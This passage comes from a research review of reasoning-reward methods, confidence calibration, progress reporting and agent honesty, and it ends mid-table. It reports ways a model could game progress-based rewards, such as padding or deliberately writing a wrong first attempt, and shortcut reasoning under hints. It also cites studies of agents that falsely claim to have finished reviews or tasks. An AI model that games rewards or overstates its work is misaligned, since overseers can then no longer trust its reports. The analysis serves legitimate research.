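In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) reward progress to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They want to reward a step for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer, and they approximate this with the fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. Entropy also falls when a model becomes sure of a wrong answer, so a step in which the model gives in to the user's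 mistake could earn a progress reward, and only the outcome reward would count against it.

### What the progress adds up to

Let c_0 be the success rate of forced answers with no reasoning and c_n the rate after the full trace. Adding up the progress of every step gives

(c_1 − c_0) + (c_2 − c_1) + … + (c_n − c_(n−1)) = c_n − c_0.

Every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

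The first value depends only on the question, so it is the same for every trace in a GRPO group. The last is close to 1 if the trace ends in a right answer and close to 0 if it doesn't. Adding the total to a trace's reward therefore mostly counts the outcome reward twice. Two correct traces for the same question get almost the same reward, even if one made the answer available after 500 tokens and the other after 5,000.

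Unlike total progress, regret is smaller when the answer arrives early, so total progress is a poor substitute for it. MRT partly avoids this problem by comparing outputs that continue from a cut with outputs that stop there, which brings back information about timing.

Progress rewards can still change what a model learns if each step receives its own share. In the invented geometry trace from the opening section, the forced-answer curve goes from 0.10 to 0.15, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Two common ways of assigning credit give very different results:

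| Stretch of reasoning | Its own progress | Progress from here to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cut 1 to cut 2 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Cut 2 to cut 3 (chooses a method) | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Cut 3 to cut 4 (decisive calculation) | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Cut 4 to cut 5 (checks) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the middle column, most of the credit goes to the calculation. In the last column, the steps that prepared for it also get credit. Beigi and colleagues assign credit this second way before subtracting a baseline. The final checks get very little credit in either column.

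Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of redistribution potential-based shaping, which dates from 1999. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses it to spread the reward for a conversation over its turns. The potential, a running score for how well the conversation is going, is zero at the start and end, so the total reward stays the same.

Rewarding tokens separately can change the update even when the total reward stays the same. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives the example of an output with two tokens, where the first earns +1 and the second −1. Giving both tokens the total of zero would teach the model nothing, while crediting them separately makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The paper warns that such an update doesn't necessarily improve the model.

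Yue and colleagues' sharing rule protects less against padding than telescoping does. In the example above, the three steps earn 1.575 in total, although accuracy rises by only 0.9. Three equal rises of 0.3 would have earned 0.9. A model could in principle earn more reward by writing a few useless steps before one that raises accuracy sharply. The shorter outputs suggest this didn't happen on a large scale.

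Equally accurate traces can still differ in the number of tokens they use. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (Hou, Li and You, 2026) defines a step's progress as two numbers, the change in the completion success rate and the number of tokens the step saves overall. In one of the paper's examples, a step beginning "But wait, hold on" left the estimated success rate unchanged and made the expected solution 620 tokens longer.

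### Early certainty and flawed reasoning

Progress rewards favour answers that arrive early, but Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) see early answers as a warning sign in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*. They argue that if a model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, the text that follows can't influence the answer and doesn't need to be sound.

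They tested this on two 32-billion-parameter models. They cut each trace at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and recorded how often forced answers matched the model's own final answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between this match rate and the position in the trace, which is 1 if the rate always rises. They called a trace prematurely confident if its correlation was below 0.4. OpenAI's o3-mini audited the traces by breaking them into single statements and checking each one against the question and the earlier statements.

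| Benchmark | Flaws per prematurely confident trace | Flaws per other trace |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference on CSQA is large, but the one on MuSR is small enough that it reverses at some thresholds. Among CSQA traces with correct answers, 10.0% of the prematurely confident ones contained a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the others, so wrong answers don't explain the difference. Replacing o3-mini with DeepSeek-R1 narrowed the difference over all CSQA traces to 30.0% against 20.4%. On the other three benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 found flaws in nearly every trace, so the share of flawed traces no longer distinguished the groups.

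A typical flaw is a final answer that contradicts the reasoning. When asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, one model wrote that murder leads to jail and so doesn't prevent it, then chose "go to jail". Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. Asked which idea a man named James might not like, the model reasons that he would favor a "control model" and chooses "manual". Gai and colleagues present this as a contradiction, but the question asks for an idea James wouldn't like, so it is sensible to rule out one he would.

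Another problem is that the rank correlation measures whether the curve rises but not how high it starts. The correlation is low when a model has the answer from the beginning, but also when its forced answers jump around on a hard question, where flaws are probably more common anyway. Comparing several traces for the same question would show how much of the association between low correlation and flaws comes from difficulty.

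In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that early certainty can reveal bad reasoning, because they created the bad reasoning on purpose. In one setting, they stated in the prompt that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer was correct. In another, they trained models on questions whose index number gave away the answer. In a third, they used a training reward that accepted any answer divisible by 5. They labelled a trace as a shortcut if its answer passed only with the hint or the faulty reward in place.

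Forced answers in shortcut traces tended to be confident from early on. For a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, a detector based on this pattern had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. A GPT-4o monitor that read only the text scored 0.60 to 0.64. The comparison somewhat favours the detector because the researchers had tuned its threshold on similar data, but the monitor did worst in every setting. These models had not been trained with a penalty for early certainty, so the results don't show whether the pattern would persist after such training.

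### Progressive confidence shaping

Gai and colleagues turned their measurement into a training signal, which they call progressive confidence shaping. It changes one step of GRPO:

1. The model writes eight traces for a question, and each receives an ordinary GRPO advantage A.
2. The system cuts each trace at six points: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length.
3. It forces ten answers at each cut and records the share that are correct, c_1 to c_6.
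4. It calculates a weighted score, s = 0.5c_1 + 0.3c_2 + 0.1c_3 − 0.1c_4 − 0.3c_5 − 0.5c_6.
5. Every token in the trace gets the new advantage A − ηs, where η sets the strength of the penalty.

Correct forced answers raise the score if they come early in the trace and lower it if they come late, and a lower score is better for the model. The system uses the ten samples for Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 467 + 524 − 55 = 936). For mathematics and science questions, it instead reads off the probability of the correct answer, which takes less compute.

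In training, the curve records whether forced answers match the answer key, whereas in the audit it recorded whether they matched the model's final answer. A trace that settles on a wrong answer at the start and never changes it therefore has a curve of zeros, so it scores zero and receives no penalty. This is the most worrying kind of early certainty, and only the outcome reward discourages it.

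The word "penalty" is slightly misleading for correct traces, because in practice nearly all of them get a bonus. A curve that rises at all has a negative score, and subtracting that score raises the advantage. The bonus is smaller if the right answer was available early.

| Test | Outcome reward (%) | With shaping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Countdown | 19.1 | 61.1 |
| Easy Countdown | 79.2 | 81.4 |
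| SciQA science questions, 1.7-billion-parameter model | 68.5 | 72.6 |
| SciQA, 8-billion-parameter model | 71.7 | 77.5 |
| Hard competition problems, 7-billion-parameter model | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| AIME 2025, right at least once in 64 attempts | 36.7 | 43.3 |

The AIME gain is only two problems out of 30. The other results are more solid, and the gain on hard Countdown is very large for such a small change to the reward. Gai and colleagues set η to 0.01 for that task. A correct trace with a rising curve scores between −0.9 and 0, so the shaping adds at most 0.009 to its advantage. By comparison, if two traces in a group of eight are correct, the outcome reward gives each of them an advantage of about 1.7.

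The shaping may help by providing a signal when all eight traces are wrong, which is common on hard problems. Ordinary advantages are then all zero, but with shaping, a wrong trace that comes close to the right answer late on still gets a little credit. To test this explanation, Gai and colleagues applied the shaping only to correct traces. Accuracy was still 24 points higher than with ordinary training. They conclude that discouraging early certainty improves reasoning by itself.

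The ablation shows that partial credit can't explain the whole gain, though the remaining 18 points may well depend on it. The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of answer timing, because the shaped version also gives a bonus to correct traces in general. Giving every correct trace the same small bonus would be a useful comparison.

Luck may also have played a part. The ordinary model solved only 24.0% of hard Countdown problems at least once in 128 attempts, barely more than the 19.1% it solved in a single attempt. It had apparently collapsed into giving nearly the same answer every time. The paper's appendix reports an ordinary baseline of about 30%, which suggests that results vary between runs or checkpoints. If a small change decides whether a run collapses, measuring the effect would require several runs of each kind.

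### Three curves compared

Three invented forced-answer curves for correct answers show what each reward favors. In curve A, the answer is available almost at once. Curve B rises gradually, and curve C stays flat until it jumps in the middle.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the trace | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
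| 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average correctness (higher is better) | 0.825 | 0.517 | 0.550 |
| Summed progress (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shaping score (lower is better) | −0.485 | −0.650 | −0.810 |

Anytime training with equally likely deadlines would reward A most, because A has the highest average. Summed progress gives the curves equal rewards. Progressive confidence shaping rewards A least, as intended, but it rewards the sudden jump in C more than the gradual rise in B.

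Rewriting the score explains this odd preference. The six weights add up to zero, so only the rises between cuts matter:

s = −(0.5d_1 + 0.8d_2 + 0.9d_3 + 0.8d_4 + 0.5d_5),

where d_1 is the rise from 0% to 20% of the trace, d_2 the rise from 20% to 40%, and so on. The shaping is therefore a progress reward that pays most for progress in the middle. A jump in the last fifth of the trace earns exactly as much as the same jump in the first fifth. The best possible score, −0.9, goes to a curve that stays at 0 through the 40% cut and reaches 1 by the 60% cut.

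No curve by itself shows that a model's reasoning is dishonest. A could come from a model that solves the problem quickly and then checks its work carefully. Such a model would be accurate if it wrote "I have the answer, now I'll verify it" at the 20% mark. The shaping favors C whether it comes from long preparation followed by a decisive calculation or from filler followed by an answer that the model could have given earlier.

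### More reasoning, or later evidence of it

A model can lower its shaping score by relying more on its reasoning, so that the answer isn't available until the middle, or by delaying when it writes the decisive step. Because the cuts are made at fractions of the trace, the score also depends on how much text comes before and after that step. Suppose the answer becomes available at token 100 of a 500-token trace, or 20% of the way through. If the model drops 300 tokens of checking from the end, the same step comes at 50%. If it instead adds 300 tokens of filler at the start and removes 300 from the end, the step comes at 80%.

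A model could also game the reward by deliberately writing a wrong attempt first. Forced answers tend to be wrong while the latest text points to a wrong answer, and they become right when the model corrects itself. In Countdown, a deliberate wrong attempt would look just like a genuine one, because trying combinations that fail is a normal part of the search.

The shaped advantage applies only to the trace and not to the forced answers, so training does not directly reward the model for answering badly when interrupted. Any pressure to hide an answer acts on the trace. The first cut comes before any reasoning, so its forced answers don't depend on the trace.

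Gai and colleagues report that the average score fell from −0.018 to −0.298 on hard Countdown and from −0.276 to −0.444 on the easy version. On its own this proves little, since it is the quantity they trained on. Higher accuracy also lowers the average, because wrong traces score about zero and correct ones usually score below it. Dividing by accuracy gives a rough score per correct trace:

| Task | Outcome reward | With shaping |
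|---|---|---|
| Hard Countdown | −0.09 | −0.49 |
| Easy Countdown | −0.35 | −0.55 |

On hard Countdown, the model trained only on outcomes scored −0.09, so close to zero that its reasoning can't have contributed much. If the curve never falls, the whole trace raised the success rate of forced answers by less than 0.2. With shaping, the rise must have been at least 0.5. The shaped model also solved three times as many problems, which merely postponing answers can't achieve. This is the strongest evidence that the training is more than cosmetic, and for this task it is fairly convincing.

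The results on Easy Countdown are harder to interpret, because accuracy improved by only 2.2 points while the curves changed considerably. The model may have learned to work out answers it used to guess, or it may have postponed answers it would have found anyway.

The other evidence comes from an audit of the written traces. On hard Countdown, the share with at least one flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Most of this drop follows from higher accuracy, because the audit automatically counts a wrong final equation as a flaw. Among correct traces, the share fell from 23.5% to 9.2% on the hard version and from 11.2% to 3.1% on the easy version. The written reasoning in correct traces therefore became sounder, but one would also expect this from a model that had learned to present its answer well.

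Gai and colleagues also tested whether shaped models are more open about outside influences. They added a misleading hint to mathematics problems and searched the traces for phrases that acknowledge it, such as a mention of the professor who supposedly gave the answer. Acknowledgments rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME problems and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, though most of the shaped model's traces still didn't mention the hint. They interpret the increase as a sign that the answer now comes from the written reasoning. However, the search counts a mention whether or not the model followed the hint, so it can't show that the trace named what drove the answer.

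The paper calls its forced answers "probes", but Gai and colleagues don't report any test that examines the model's activations. An activation probe would be most useful on easy Countdown, at the 20% and 40% cuts. If it could read the final equation there while forced answers were still wrong, the training would have delayed the visible evidence of a decision more than the decision itself. If the probe couldn't find the equation, that would support Gai and colleagues' interpretation, provided that the same probe could find such equations in models that had clearly settled on them.

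## Training models to report their own progress and confidence

Some researchers train models to write a progress figure or a confidence level, or train an activation probe to supply the figure. A model rewarded for its forced-answer curve does not have to report either one.

Such a figure can mean at least three things. It can be the chance that the model eventually solves the problem, the chance that it would be right if it answered at once, or the share of the trace already written. At the first cut of the invented geometry trace in the opening section, the first two were 60% and 10%, and the third would be 20% if the cut came a fifth of the way through. The differences matter most when an attempt fails, because a trace that ends in a wrong answer still reaches 100% of its length, while both chances of being right may stay near zero throughout.

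A prompt can easily mix these up. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Think Just Enough*, have models rate their confidence on a ten-level scale whenever they write "Wait". The prompt asks about the current steps, whether the model has explored the problem enough, and the final answer, so a rating could describe any of these. The ratings are still useful, since stopping QwQ-32B the first time it rated itself "almost certain" shortened its traces on five benchmarks from an average of 9,260 tokens to 7,512 and raised accuracy from 76.8% to 79.2%. But the ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and on AIME 2024 they correlated only weakly (0.33) with a measure based on token probabilities. Kim and colleagues didn't train the models to rate themselves, which would require a definite target and a way to score reports against it.

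### Why the Brier score favors the true probability

For reports of success, a common choice is the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the reported probability and a is 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. Lower is better. If the true probability of success is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the model does best with q = p. With p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6, 0.33 for reporting 0.9 and 0.40 for reporting 1. The squaring is essential because if the penalty were the distance between q and a, it would average 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1, so the model would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong. Statisticians call a score proper if the true probability is the best report.

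Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to an outcome reward. After reasoning and answering, the model states its confidence q and receives

R = a − (q − a)².

A model that reports its true probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The outcome reward is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Some proper scores have this problem even with an outcome reward. With a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, an honest report on an answer with an even chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake with zero confidence earns 0.

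*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over different tolerances for risk. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves a similar result for a loss on confidence tokens. Under that loss, the model does best by putting all its probability on the confidence level closest to its true chance of being right.

The method works well on questions like those in training. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. The error was 0.37 with an outcome reward alone and 0.03 with the Brier term added. Accuracy was about the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other datasets, the error rose from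 0.40 before training to 0.46 with the outcome reward alone, and fell to 0.21 with the Brier term.

The "true probability" in this argument depends on what information the report uses. Suppose that half of a model's attempts at a problem go well and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half contain a sign error and succeed 20% of the time. A model that always reports 0.55 is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of about 0.25. A model that reports 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the attempt, is also perfectly calibrated, but it gets a lower, and therefore better, average score of 0.125. Training therefore favors the more informative report, regardless of where the information comes from. If attempts with sign errors also contained more hesitant phrases, a model could earn the same reward by responding to the phrases as by detecting the error.

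Equally calibrated confidence estimates can differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. In Damani and colleagues' mathematics results, the model's stated confidence and separately trained classifiers both had a calibration error of 0.10. But the classifiers scored 0.78 at telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.67 for stated confidence, where 0.5 is chance.

Their model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a number. When they told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained only on outcomes lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and the model could give a fairly well calibrated number without writing the analysis first. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using the model's stated confidence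 in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### A progress bar inside the trace

*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* describes models trained to report how much of their reasoning trace they have written. The researchers split DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces into segments and inserted a marker after each one with the percentage written so far. In a trace with segments of 300, 500 and 200 tokens, the markers would be 30, 80 and 100. These labels require no answer key. The researchers trained three small models to imitate the marked traces, weighting the marker tokens five times as heavily as ordinary text.

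Because the markers come at fairly regular intervals, a model can learn to continue the pattern, writing 40 after 10, 20 and 30 without using anything in the reasoning. To discourage this, the researchers masked each earlier marker during training with a probability that rose from 0 to 0.5. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, masking reduced the average error from 0.231 to 0.161, so the bar was off by about 16 percentage points. If markers are spread evenly through a trace, a bar stuck at 50% would have an error of about 0.25. The unmasked version was barely better than that, and the two smaller models mostly did worse.

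Masking made the reports less dependent on earlier ones. When the researchers deleted all earlier markers from a sample of 50 traces, the unmasked model's error rose from 0.239 to 0.264, while the masked model's error fell slightly, from 0.175 to 0.167. But a model can also predict progress from the number of tokens so far and the usual length of a trace. The table compares the masked model's reports with simple predictions for the same traces. The other tasks include logic puzzles and spatial reasoning.

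| Prediction | Error on mathematics | Error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B's reports, with masking | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| From the average length of all traces | 0.270 | 0.091 |
| From the average length for the same task | 0.238 | 0.085 |
| From the median length for the same task | 0.275 | 0.061 |
| From the model's previous report and the tokens written since | 0.168 | 0.157 |

On mathematics, the masked model clearly beat the length averages, while the unmasked model only matched the best of them. The averages have an unfair advantage because they use the lengths of finished traces from the test itself. The baseline in the last row keeps the total length implied by the previous report and updates only the position. It was almost as accurate as the new report, so reading the latest segment of reasoning added very little. Some agreement between the two is expected because consecutive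 markers are close together.

The length averages did much better on the other tasks, but we can probably learn little about progress from those results. The masked model got only 1.8% of the questions right. For the smallest model, the median length predicted progress with an error below 0.01, which is possible only if nearly all traces for a task were about equally long. The traces may have hit a length limit.

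Progress can be hard to predict because the same cut trace can have long or short continuations. To measure this variation, the researchers sampled eight completions from each of 3,000 cut traces. For Qwen3-4B, the progress implied by each completion differed from the average for its cut trace by 0.027. This variation therefore explains little of the 0.161 error, although the test covered only MATH500 and the variation may be larger on harder problems.

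The original model's activations already contained some of the information missing from the masked model's reports. On 40 traces longer than 16,000 tokens, an activation probe on the original Qwen3-4B predicted progress with an error of 0.137, while the masked model's reports on its own long traces had an error of 0.194. Training a model to report its progress therefore doesn't ensure that its reports include all the information about progress in its activations.

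Reporting progress had little effect on accuracy. Qwen3-4B's score on the mathematics benchmarks fell from 62.7% to 58.1% after training with markers, and to 57.6% after the same training without them.

Even a perfect progress bar of this kind would only predict length, so it would show a model as nearly finished when the model was about to give up after 10,000 tokens of dead ends. Methods for controlling length often don't need the model to report anything. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025) trains a separate predictor on cut traces to estimate how many tokens remain. In *BudgetThinker* (2025), the system inserts special tokens into the trace, and the model learns to use them to stay within a token budget. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.9% across the budgets tested.

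### How early activations predict success

Activation probes can also predict whether the model will succeed, apparently from very early in the trace. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained simple probes on Qwen3-8B's activations while it worked on 1,500 MATH problems. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe distinguished future successes from failures with a score of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. David interprets this as an early internal self-assessment.

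Much of the signal probably reflects problem difficulty, since a few words of reasoning can hardly reveal much about the attempt itself. The model solved 85.1% of the easy half of the problems and 32.1% of the hard half, so a predictor using only that split would score about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it picked up more than the split. But difficulty also varies within each half, and David generated only one trace per problem, so the experiment can't show whether the probe detected promising attempts or just easier problems.

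David stopped traces at 512 tokens, and 566 of them reached that limit, so the probe may have partly predicted whether the model would finish within it.

David also found that the probe's overall score fell at later cuts, although its performance within each difficulty group stayed nearly constant. As with forced answers at late deadlines, the score fell mostly because the mix of problems still running had changed.

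*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* reports results for probes that predict a different target, whether the intermediate answer the model has just reached is correct. On problems like those used to train them, the probes usually had calibration errors of 0.10 or less. They were much less reliable on other kinds of problem. A probe trained on logic questions ranked answers to AIME problems as well as one trained on AIME itself (0.81 against 0.80), but its calibration error was 0.31 instead of 0.10, so the percentages it gave were misleading.

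Stopping reasoning early with the same probes could reduce token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. The models' activations therefore contained evidence of correctness that the models didn't use to decide when to stop.

### Training confidence at every cut

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLCM, a method that uses a probe's confidence as part of a training reward. During reinforcement learning, the system cuts each trace at several token budgets, makes the model answer several times at each cut and records the share of correct answers. A small activation probe learns to predict that share, which estimates the chance that the model would be right if it answered at that point.

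The system then sorts the cuts into those where at least half of the forced answers are correct and those where fewer are. The reward for the trace is

R = (1 if the final answer is right, −1 if wrong) + λ × (average confidence at the better cuts − average confidence at the worse cuts).

In the invented geometry trace, forced answers were mostly right only at the last two of the five cuts. If the probe read 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, it would average 0.85 over the last two cuts and 0.27 over the first three, a margin of 0.58. With λ = 0.1, this adds only 0.058 to the reward. If all the cuts are on one side, the missing average counts as zero, so a trace that has the right answer from the start can get the full margin.

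The margin isn't a proper score. A cut where 60% of forced answers are right counts as a better cut, and the reward keeps growing as the probe's reading there approaches 1. Only the probe's own training, which uses a proper score, ties the readings to actual success rates. The margin reward changes only the language model, which can increase the margin by producing activations that the probe can separate more easily. This might mean that the model represents its progress more clearly, or that it has picked up a distinctive way of writing once it has an answer.

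The table compares calibration errors for several rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All of them include an outcome reward.

| Added reward | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (probe trained afterwards) | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.195 |
| Brier score at the final answer only | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Brier score at every cut | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
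| Margin at every cut (RLCM) | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 |

Moving the Brier reward from the final answer to every cut accounts for most of the improvement over the final-answer version. Switching from the Brier score to the margin helped less, and hardly at all on AIME 2024. Surprisingly, the Brier reward at the final answer did worse than no confidence reward. Proper scores define the best possible report, but training may not produce it. The model also can't choose the reported number directly in this setup, because the number comes from the probe.

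Across the five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM's average calibration error was 0.091, compared with 0.101 for the model before training and 0.130 after training with outcome rewards alone. Accuracy was almost the same as with outcome rewards alone, 61.8% against 62.1%. The improvement in calibration carried over to coding, where the error fell from 0.130 to 0.051, but only slightly to science and logic questions. Wang and colleagues also found that RLCM had the lowest error at nearly every token budget, which is the most relevant result for progress reports.

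On AIME 2025, ordinary reinforcement learning made the model write fewer self-corrections in its reasoning traces, such as "wait, let me reconsider", while RLCM kept them about as common as before. This shows that the RLCM-trained model still expresses doubt about as often, but not whether it does so when its reasoning is going wrong.

### How the training method changes confidence

A model's confidence also changes when training doesn't target it directly. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways on the same problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct traces from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it was trained with an outcome reward. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own traces and learned to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token.

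They measure confidence by how strongly the model favors a few possible next tokens. They tested whether this measure, taken before any reasoning, predicts which problems the model will solve, and whether it can identify traces worth stopping early. They also tested whether voting among only the most confident tenth of finished traces beats an ordinary majority vote. The first and last columns are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

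| Training | Before reasoning: predicting success (0.5 is chance) | During: AIME 2024 accuracy with all tokens → with 30% (%) | After: majority vote → confident traces only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 18.8 → 26.9 | 59.8 → 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 21.6 → 22.9 | 57.4 → 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8 → 26.5 | 58.5 → 53.5 |

Distillation gave the most useful confidence before reasoning, supervised fine-tuning gave the clearest benefit from early stopping, and reinforcement learning gave the most useful confidence at the end. A single calibration score for the finished answer would not show these differences.

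After reinforcement learning, the model apparently still distinguished easy problems from hard ones, but its token probabilities tended to be higher on the hard ones. Li and colleagues describe this as a weaker ability to judge difficulty, but a score of 0.320 is well below chance, so the signal still contains information, with the direction reversed. On MATH500, reinforcement learning scored 0.255, and reading high confidence as a sign of difficulty would turn that into 0.745, slightly better than distillation's 0.734.

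Late in the distilled model's traces, wrong traces also become more confident than right ones. Li and colleagues therefore tried using only the first 60% of each distilled trace and only the last 40% of each trace from reinforcement learning. This raised the accuracy of voting among the most confident tenth of traces from 62.8% to 63.3% for reinforcement learning and from 53.5% to 55.0% for distillation, where it was still worse than a majority vote. These small differences aren't reliable, because they chose the ranges using AIME 2024, one of the four test benchmarks, and the two AIME sets are tiny.

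*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on training data that include questions about whether an answer is correct. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by raising accuracy, so overconfidence can shrink even if a model hasn't become better at judging its answers.

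### Agents' reports and the work they finished

When a model works as an agent, using tools to edit files or change a customer's account, researchers can check its reports more easily because they can compare them with what it did. *BAGEN* (2026) applies cut traces to such tasks. It replays the record of a finished task up to a given turn and prompts the agent to estimate the remaining cost. The agent gives a range or answers that the task is impossible, and the benchmark scores the estimate against the actual remaining cost. Because the task is already finished, making the estimates doesn't add to its cost.

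Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, required agents in a simulated customer-service job to end each message with a tag for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation and inspecting the state of the simulated accounts.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag at least 90% of the time before acting and about 88% of the time after finishing, but only 6–12% of the time during the work. When they were wrong during the work, they usually named a stage they had already passed. Ignoring formatting problems, GPT-6 Astra was right every time during the work but only 48% of the time after finishing, when it often failed to report that the task was done. Reports could be wrong even when the model succeeded at the task, as in one GPT-5.5 run where both reports during the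 work were inaccurate.

These errors don't necessarily come from poor self-knowledge. In a second test with scripted tasks, many agents left out the report or called another tool instead. Telling them the true stage hardly helped, so in that test much of the problem was delivering the report.

In another experiment, Wang, Wang and Wu removed a tool that the agent needed and told it that another system would handle the unfinished step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the state of the task hadn't changed. Some agents may have meant that their own part was finished. Even so, the agents' reports depended more on whether they had anything left to do than on whether the task was done.

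*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of claim. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files and used the record of tool calls to check which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it, which is a generous standard. The tasks were feasible, since all the files would have fit in the models' context windows.

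Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok 4.6 made false claims in 10% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 66%. A language model classified the reports, so individual labels may be wrong, but the record of opened files didn't depend on that classification.

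The agents had the evidence they needed for an accurate report, since their own tool calls were in their context. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning can teach models to look successful to a grader, but their experiment doesn't test what causes the false claims.

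Tool records and test results would be obvious labels for training agents to report honestly, but they can miss false claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it examines overstate success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to a branch and reported that it was done. The pull request it was supposed to update used a different branch, so the changes never reached it. Rewarding reports for agreeing with the tests would have reinforced this false report.

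## Training answers to depend on the written steps

Researchers can check an agent's report against its tool calls, but they have no such record for checking a reasoning trace on a mathematics problem. Some have therefore tried to make the answer depend on the trace. If the written steps cause the answer, removing or altering one should change it, and a reader should be able to see where the answer came from. Progressive confidence shaping has a similar aim but works only through the timing of forced answers, while other methods interfere with the steps directly.

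### Replacing a step with an irrelevant fact

The training method in *LIFT* scores every step of a trace:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer.
2. The system replaces one step with an irrelevant fact. It searches about 350,000 facts and equations for the group closest to the step's topic, then picks the member of that group least like the step. The model rewrites the fact in the style of the original step.
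3. The model continues from there and writes a new ending.
4. The system measures how much log-probability the original answer has lost.

LIFT then trains the model on the altered traces that score between 0.5 and 8, giving more weight to higher scores. In traces that score below 0.5, the model has typically ignored the irrelevant fact or corrected itself. In those above 8, the new text is typically incoherent. The replaced step and everything before it have no weight in training, so the model learns the reasoning that came after the irrelevant fact without learning to write such facts. For the higher-scoring traces, LIFT also appends the correct answer and trains the model on it.

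This last step can work against dependence, because LIFT selects traces whose reasoning has moved away from the original answer. If that answer was right, the model learns to write it after reasoning that points to a different one. Without any training on answers, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K was 3.14 instead of 1.33, which fits this explanation, but its accuracy was only 39.2% instead of 86.7%.

The table compares LIFT with a version of each model fine-tuned only for accuracy. SVAMP contains simple arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.

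| Model and benchmark | Replaced-step score | Truncation score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
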